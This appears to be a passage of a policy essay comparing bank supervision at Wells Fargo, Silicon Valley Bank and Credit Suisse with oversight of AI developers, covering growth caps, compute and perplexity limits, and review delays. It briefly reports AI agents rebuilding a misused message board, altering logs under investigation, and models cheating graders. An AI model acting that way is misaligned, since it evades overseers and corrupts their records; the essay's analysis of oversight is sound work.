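The type of limit should depend on the fault. If a developer's product harms the people who use it, a limit on new customers is proportionate and simple to check. That limit would have done nothing about OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026, because they were running in the company's own tests. An overseer would do better to address that fault by limiting how much work agents do inside the company, measured by computing power rather than by the number of agents, since one fast agent can do the work of ten slow ones.

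Some of the figures already exist. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well staff oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The company plans to have embedded evaluators monitor these measures. An overseer needs a baseline like this before any dispute begins, because a company that expects a cap has a reason to inflate its starting figure. For Wells Fargo, the Fed had the bank's 2017 accounts.

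Training compute looks most like a bank's total assets, but it has a flaw that bank assets do not. If developers learn to get three times as much from the same computing power each year, a fixed limit allows

3 × 3 = 9

times as much useful training after two years. To keep the useful amount constant, the overseer would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year.

A threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency is a reasonable starting estimate. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a gain of 2.8 times a year. Their range of 5 to 14 months implies a gain of 3 to 28 times over two years, which is too wide to set a schedule of cuts in advance. The rate may also be higher now that AI does a growing share of the research.

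Inflation tightened the Fed's cap on Wells Fargo's assets. The cap was fixed in dollars, and US consumer prices rose by about 30% while it was in force, so it became almost a quarter smaller in real terms. If an overseer copied the Fed's order and fixed an AI developer's training compute at last year's level, that cap would loosen every month as training methods became more efficient.

### The proposals of late 2026

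Because of this problem, some developers would rather limit what their models can do. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed shared limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

A language model gives a probability to each word that might come next. Suppose it gives the three words that actually follow probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, and its cube root is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers usually report the logarithm of the perplexity, called the loss, and measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

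Under the limits Kaplan (2026) describes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each company would promise not to go past a given level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough, and would then move on to the next level. Pachocki published OpenAI's own perplexity figures going back to GPT-3.5. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanks the company for publishing them despite a real disadvantage to itself, and considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. He also quotes a commentator who prefers a perplexity limit to a limit on computing power, because efficiency gains account for so much of the recent acceleration. A model that learns more from the same chips will have a lower perplexity, so a perplexity limit still restricts capability as training becomes more efficient, while a compute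 limit restricts it less.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea. They want developers to agree on how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit because it leaves out much of what makes a model capable and developers could easily game it. For example, a company might keep the kind of text used for the measurement out of training, so that the model predicted that text badly but stayed almost as useful.

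Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that loss does not measure. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Any loss limit that allowed GPT-4o would also have allowed o3. Models also learn to cheat their graders during reinforcement learning, so a badly designed limit could make them less trustworthy without making them less powerful.

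This is a strong objection to using loss alone. It is weaker if the overseer also limits reinforcement learning and tested ability, and Pachocki did propose using other measurements. Total assets were also a crude guide to the danger at Wells Fargo. The Fed could use them because accountants had long agreed on how to count them, but AI developers have not agreed on how to measure capability.

Anthropic, meanwhile, chose to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed on 30 November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more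 than a few months apart.

A six-week delay may matter a great deal to Anthropic's competitive position, but it will probably slow the field as a whole much less, because rivals can keep training.

### Who could order an AI developer to stop growing

A company that pauses voluntarily chooses the date, the reason and the test for starting again. Anthropic can resume in January whether or not anyone outside the company agrees that its security has improved. The pause still has value because the company gave something up and set an example. But a voluntary pause helps only if managers are already willing to stop, and an overseer most needs a cap for managers who would not stop on their own.

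The Fed's order was also voluntary in a narrow sense, because Wells Fargo consented to it. In doing so, the bank gave up its right to a hearing and to court review, and it could not withdraw afterward. An AI developer's promise to limit its growth would likewise have to be impossible to withdraw before anyone could treat it as a cap.

The Fed's power to limit Wells Fargo's growth came from section 8(b) of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, which applies to banks and the companies that own them. No federal law gives an agency comparable power over AI developers. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to disable a model, but those controls exist to keep technology from foreigners and are poorly suited to supervising a company's internal repairs. A state attorney general could sue for an injunction, but that would take time and require a breach of existing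 law. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to restrict a general-purpose model on the EU market or withdraw it, but not to control what an American company trains or runs at home.

In the United States, a real cap would need either a new law or a binding contract. In June, Anthropic proposed letting the government block a model's deployment over four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The company also asked for protection against political favouritism. Its proposal would cover release but not internal use. Amodei went further in his November essay, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists a "speed limit" among the five things he wants in any federal law. The limit is meant to keep AI from taking over the work of improving itself.

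A contract could come sooner. The six companies in the White House Accord could agree to let an outside body freeze a company's size, by a stated measure, if it misses a deadline for repairs. They would need legal advice first, because competitors who agree to restrict output can break antitrust law. The contract would also have to last for a fixed number of years, because a company that could cancel at a month's notice could withdraw whenever it didn't want to pause.

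### Conditions for imposing and lifting a cap

The Fed's reasons for capping Wells Fargo's growth suggest that an overseer should limit a company's growth only if the company has missed a deadline to fix a fault identified in writing, and growth would make that fault worse. More accounts did so at Wells Fargo, and more unmonitored agents would do so at an AI developer. If a model is likely to cause grave harm within days, the overseer needs the power to stop it outright instead of capping growth.

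To avoid another eight-year wait, the cap should take effect automatically when the company misses the deadline, unless a senior official explains in writing why it should not. The deadline could be 60 days, as it was for Wells Fargo's plans. The overseer should list the exceptions at the start. Security fixes and work on the fault itself should not count towards the limit, and in an emergency the company could do extra work if it gave up the profit.

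Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop is "a claim, not a fact" until someone has used or tested it. An overseer could test a cap with little effort by asking each developer to hold its internal agents to a set amount of computing power for one day and checking the meter readings. A developer that could not do this in a drill would also be unable to obey a real cap.

On the day the cap begins, the overseer should also set the tests for lifting it. Suppose a company must keep its incident rate below a set level for a quarter, and a company with unrepaired controls would do so by luck one time in ten. If the overseer requires two good quarters in a row, that company would pass by luck only one time in a hundred, provided the quarters are independent. A company with sound controls that passes nine quarters out of ten would pass both about 81% of the time, so roughly one sound company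 in five would have to wait longer than it should.

The Fed's two stages are worth copying. Wells Fargo could resume growing once its repairs were working, but the checks continued until the repairs had lasted. However, the overseer should choose the outside reviewers instead of approving the company's choice, and should publish their findings. Warren and Waters complained that the Fed had justified the end of the cap with a "vague two-page order" and asked to see the examination reports. Much of that material was confidential, but the Fed could have published which controls the reviewers tested, how many cases they sampled and how many failed.

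Seven years, the length of the Wells Fargo cap, would be far too long for an AI developer, whose models may be obsolete within a year. If the company has not met the tests after six months, the overseer should decide publicly whether to lower the cap. After a year, the overseer should have to show that the cap still limits what it was meant to limit. If the cap is on training compute, the overseer would have to measure again how much a developer can do with the same chips.

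## Where the comparison between a bank and an AI developer fails

A seven-year growth cap is possible at a bank but would be absurd at an AI developer, and timescale is only one of the differences between them. Some differences weaken the lessons of Wells Fargo, some strengthen them, and a few reverse them. The lessons also come mostly from one scandal, so it helps to test them against Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse, which collapsed even though their supervisors had found many problems.

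### Examiners had powers that auditors lack

The OCC's examiners had legal authority to ask for any document, and the bank could not send them away. An AI developer's outside evaluators usually have only the rights a contract gives them, and the White House Accord sets no penalty for a company that grants them few. The simplest lesson of the case, that overseers should use their powers, is therefore less useful to these evaluators.

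The missing powers also change how evaluators and companies bargain. Wills points out that a supervisor's discretion gives companies a reason to be candid, because they can hope for lighter treatment in return. An evaluator who cannot punish a company has no leniency to offer in exchange for candor. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that a bank supervisor moves from a question to a warning to an order, and that the bank knows these steps in advance. A company can ignore a warning if no order can follow it.

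METR can publish its conclusions about Anthropic, which is one advantage private evaluators have over the OCC. The OCC's MRAs were confidential, so customers and shareholders could not react to them. Publication may put pressure on a company that no regulator can order to change, although redactions reduce the effect.

Companies can also agree to oversight by contract before a law requires it. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of the clearing house that New York's banks ran before the Federal Reserve existed. When there were rumours about a member, the clearing house inspected its books, and it suspended or expelled any bank that did not pass. But those banks needed the clearing house to settle payments with one another. AI developers do not depend on their rivals in this way, so expulsion from a voluntary body would hurt them much less.

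### Refunds cannot repair every harm

In September 2016 the OCC ordered Wells Fargo to reimburse the customers it had harmed (Curry, 2016). Refunds did not cover everything, since a customer who lost a mortgage because of a damaged credit score may never have got the house, but most of the direct cost was money the bank could pay back later. An AI developer could not undo the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) in the same way, because nobody can get every copy back.

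The larger the possible harm, the less evidence an overseer needs before acting. Suppose a pause costs $10 million and would prevent the harm completely. If the harm would be $50 million, the pause is worth its cost when the chance of harm is above 20%. If the harm would be $10 billion, that threshold falls to 0.1%. Hardly anyone can tell a 0.1% chance from no chance, so the overseer cannot wait for reports to accumulate.

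Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people have control over irreversible decisions only if they can act beforehand. The OCC worked in the opposite order. Its examiners could let the branches keep selling while they looked into complaints, though they failed to do so, but a developer that wants to publish a model's weights should have to wait until the check is finished.

Most AI failures can be undone. An overseer would do better to list in advance the few steps that can't be, require a completed check before each, and supervise the rest in the ordinary way. Treating all the tens of thousands of episodes under investigation in 2026 as irreversible would stop nearly all work with agents.

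### Models can fail in new ways

According to Treasury OIG, the OCC's 2016 order described four categories of abuse: selling customers accounts they did not want, opening accounts without permission, moving customers' money into those accounts, and making unauthorised credit inquiries. These abuses were easy to count once somebody had identified them, because staff repeated them for years.

AI models can behave in ways that nobody explicitly programmed. Michael Hsu, who ran the OCC from 2021 to 2025, calls this emergent behaviour in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) and warns banks against fitting AI into categories made for older technology. An overseer's list of failures for one model may omit the most important failure of the next model.

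Models also repeat misconduct. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI wiped its agents' message board and rebuilt the service they had misused, but the agents built another board within days of the tests restarting. Thousands of copies of a model can share a fault from the first day, whereas a bad habit at a bank has to spread from branch to branch. Counting repeated incidents may therefore work better within one release than it would have at Wells Fargo, but worse across releases.

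An overseer can estimate how serious the problem is with a method that the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed. The chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is roughly the share of past incidents that were the only one of their kind. If 30 of 200 incidents were one-offs, the estimate is

30 ÷ 200 = 15%.

If only 2 were, the figure is 1%, and a fixed list of categories is enough. At 15%, examiners should spend much of their time reading the incidents that fit no category. The method assumes that future incidents come from the same mix as past ones, so the overseer should start a new count with each major release.

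### Banks' measures are less settled than they look

Bank regulators have agreed-upon measures of capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) and liquidity (the cash a bank can raise quickly), but AI safety has no comparable measures. Hsu writes that even banks' standard techniques for validating financial models do not work on generative AI, which needs its own kind of tests.

But the agreed measures did not cover what went wrong at Wells Fargo, and examiners there were in much the same position as an AI auditor today. The examiners told the Treasury OIG auditors that reputational risks are difficult to quantify, and that they had not worked out how large the sales problem was when the newspaper described it.

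At other banks, the agreed measures were misleading. The Federal Reserve found that one common ratio made Silicon Valley Bank's funding look stable, although its deposits were concentrated in large uninsured accounts whose owners could withdraw their money at once. Credit Suisse met its capital requirements, but only because its supervisor had eased them in 2017, according to a parliamentary inquiry summarised by the Swiss Parliament (2024). Without that concession, the bank would have fallen slightly short in 2021 and far short in 2022.

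The lack of settled measures weakens any plan for AI that relies on a numerical threshold, including triggers for investigations and caps on growth. It strengthens the case for examining actual incidents, which the Wells Fargo examiners neglected to do. An overseer could also give each measure an expiry date and renew it only if developers with worse scores later had more incidents.

### Examination plans can outlast the model

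The OCC team planned its work 6 to 18 months ahead. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, so an examination of Fable 5 planned in June for December would have started after Fable 5.2 had superseded it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long each generation took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. They call the unresolved questions that a developer carries into its next generation "review debt". A simple case shows how the delay grows. Suppose that a developer releases a model every five months, and one team of examiners needs seven months to check each:

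| Model | Released in month | Check finished in month | Delay after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 7 | 7 months |
| Second | 5 | 14 | 9 months |
| Third | 10 | 21 | 11 months |
| Fourth | 15 | 28 | 13 months |

By the time the team reports on the fourth model, the developer has released two more. A second team would stop the delay from growing, but each report would still arrive two months after the next model's release. Reports would arrive before the next release only if the checks were faster or started earlier, or if the developer released models less often.

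Speed therefore makes the lesson about flexible planning more important. Examiners should time their reviews of models by training runs and releases. A yearly review may be enough for parts of a developer that change more slowly, such as its promotion rules and the list of people who can stop a training run.

### Logs are easier to search than branches

AI agents leave written records of most of what they do that software can search, whereas an examiner who wanted to know what happened at a bank branch often had to ask someone. This difference favours AI oversight most, because a developer can add up its small failures without waiting for anyone to complain.

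People still have to read the transcripts that a search flags, but a large developer can easily afford this. Suppose that a developer has 10 million transcripts and that one in 35,000 contains a serious incident, the rate in Anthropic's search of its own tests. That makes about 286 incidents. A screening program that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless transcripts would flag about 257 real cases and 10,000 false ones. Reading them all at ten minutes each would take about 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work for one person.

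The contrast with banking is smaller than it seems, though. In 2013, Wells Fargo's own monitoring team found account activity that looked like simulated funding, so the bank could search for at least one of the abuses electronically.

AI agents under investigation may be able to alter the logs, as some did at OpenAI. Bank records mostly lacked this weakness. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a separate system, never the agent itself, should record what an agent does.

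### Rivals can take over the work

Most customers whom Wells Fargo turned away could go to another federally supervised American bank. A business turned away by a capped AI developer could instead use a foreign company, or download a model and run it on its own computers. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that once a model's weights are public, there is no company in which to place a supervisor.

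This weakens the case for capping one developer alone. If a rival has three times the capped developer's incident rate, the cap reduces total incidents only if less than a third of the displaced work goes to that rival. The overseer would have to guess that share in advance.

Competition also makes developers less willing to slow down, because a developer that slows its own work can't make its rivals do the same. Dario Amodei has said that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can go. Rosenbacke and colleagues answer that even bitter rivals have inspected each other. From 1987, American and Soviet inspectors could visit each other's missile sites. However, missiles are much easier to count than training runs, so this precedent is only partly reassuring.

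This problem is much smaller with inspection than with a cap, because an examiner who reads a developer's logs takes up some of its engineers' time but drives away few of its customers. The problem also strengthens the case for comparing all the large developers on the same question, since common findings would support a rule that applied to all of them at once.

### Were the OCC's priorities reasonable at the time?

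The OCC set its priorities just after a financial crisis. Nearly 400 American banks failed from 2009 to 2011. Wells Fargo had bought Wachovia, a large and troubled bank, in 2008 and inherited its money-laundering problems. In April 2011 the OCC issued an order over how Wells Fargo handled mortgages and foreclosures. It made sense to put foreclosures ahead of fake accounts, because a family can lose its home to a wrongful foreclosure, while the average refund on a fake account was about $32.

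Readers looking back also miss the warnings that proved harmless, because post-mortems describe only the ones that proved serious. Suppose the team saw ten worrying patterns a year, and only one had a serious fault behind it. An examiner who dismissed any one of them would have been right nine times out of ten.

That may justify not launching a big examination, but it hardly justifies doing no testing. If a small check of each pattern took five working days, checking all ten would have taken 50 days. The team had set aside 66 days for a single examination of pay, which its managers later cut.

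The examiners' papers are the best protection against hindsight because they were written before anyone knew the outcome. According to Treasury OIG, in each of their assessments for 2010, 2011 and 2012, the examiners identified sales quality and incentive gaming as the most common subject of reports to the EthicsLine. In 2010 and 2012 they also questioned whether the complaints were connected to the bank's success in beating its cross-selling goals. They did not reach a conclusion about the cause in any of the assessments.

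The priorities were reasonable when the OCC set them in 2010, but became less so each year the same warning recurred. An AI overseer could guard against this by requiring a test of any problem that tops the list two years running, whatever its risk rating.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Wells Fargo's examiners scrutinized the bank too little, so we need another case, Silicon Valley Bank, to see what happens when supervisors look closely. Silicon Valley Bank took deposits mainly from technology companies and their investors, and put much of the money into long-term bonds. Its assets tripled between 2019 and 2021. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value and depositors began to leave. On 9 March 2023 they withdrew more than $40 billion, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day. Regulators closed the bank on the morning of 10 March.

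The Federal Reserve (2023) published its own review seven weeks later, with more than two dozen confidential documents that let readers check its account. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had noted weaknesses in how it managed interest rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but didn't issue a formal finding about them until November 2022. They also spent more than seven months, starting in 2022, on an informal agreement about the bank's wider failings, but the bank collapsed before they delivered it.

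The supervisory team had grown from about 8 people to 20 in 2021, but the extra staff did not solve the problem. Supervisors kept gathering evidence while they sought agreement, an approach the Federal Reserve described as "too deliberative". The bank's earlier good rating also made them slow to lower it. An AI overseer could become slow in the same way if a developer passed its first reviews with much weaker models.

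Written testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) argues instead that supervisors were assertive enough, but about compliance processes and minor risks, and that their long list of demands did not put the most serious risks first. The record supports only part of this. Supervisors did identify a serious problem in November 2021, when they issued six findings on liquidity, one of the risks that sank the bank, but they still rated its liquidity satisfactory nine months later.

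The argument continued in September 2026, when Bowman announced the first results of an independent review that she had called for in 2023 (*Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*, 2026). The review found deep cultural failures in the Federal Reserve's supervision, according to *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026). *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that supervisors had known of Silicon Valley Bank's main weaknesses for at least nine months before it failed.

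Bowman said the results supported her own call for new reporting practices (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report*). The 2023 review had attributed the failure partly to looser rules and to policies that required supervisors to prove more before acting. Officials can therefore agree that supervisors knew about the problems and waited to act, yet recommend opposite reforms. People who read a developer's account of its own incident should expect similar disagreement about reforms, and give more weight to the documents than to the recommendations.

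### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse's supervisors went further. FINMA (2023), the Swiss financial regulator, reported that it carried out 108 on-site reviews of the bank between 2018 and 2022 and found 382 points requiring action, 113 of which it classed as high or critical risks. Since 2012 it had completed eleven enforcement proceedings against the bank, intervened in its governance and pay, and restricted some of its business. Scandals continued, clients lost confidence, and in March 2023 the authorities arranged for its rival UBS to take over the bank.

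FINMA concluded that it had reached the limits of its legal powers. It could not fine banks, and it asked for that power and for rules that would make named senior managers responsible for their areas. The parliamentary inquiry blamed the bank's leaders for the collapse and did not find that misconduct by the authorities had caused it, but it judged that FINMA's supervision was intensive but lacked impact. It regretted that FINMA had never withdrawn its recognition that the bank met the required standard of proper business conduct, a severe step that FINMA could have taken.

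A regulator that cannot impose fines has little available between a reprimand and a measure that could itself frighten clients away, and officials will hesitate to use the stronger measure. Oversight of AI developers has the same gap in 2026, between voluntary promises and an occasional export ban. An overseer needs intermediate penalties that it can use without causing a crisis.

FINMA's figures also show that a count of reviews proves little. It would be more useful to know how many of the 113 serious points the bank fixed, and how long each fix took. For AI developers, Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly suggest counting the decisions that changed after somebody challenged them.

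Incentives were a problem at all three banks. Silicon Valley Bank tied senior managers' pay to short-term results without any measure of risk, and Credit Suisse kept bonuses high in years of heavy losses. These cases give some support for inspecting what an AI developer rewards, though many banks with similar pay plans never collapsed.

The same caution applies to escalation. These banks are famous because they failed, and nobody has compared them with the banks whose problems supervisors quietly corrected. The agencies could use their own files to make this comparison. For every serious finding from the past 15 years, they could record how long the supervisor waited before moving to a stronger measure and whether the bank recovered. If supervisors waited just as long at the banks that recovered, slow escalation would explain the failures less well than the post-mortems suggest.
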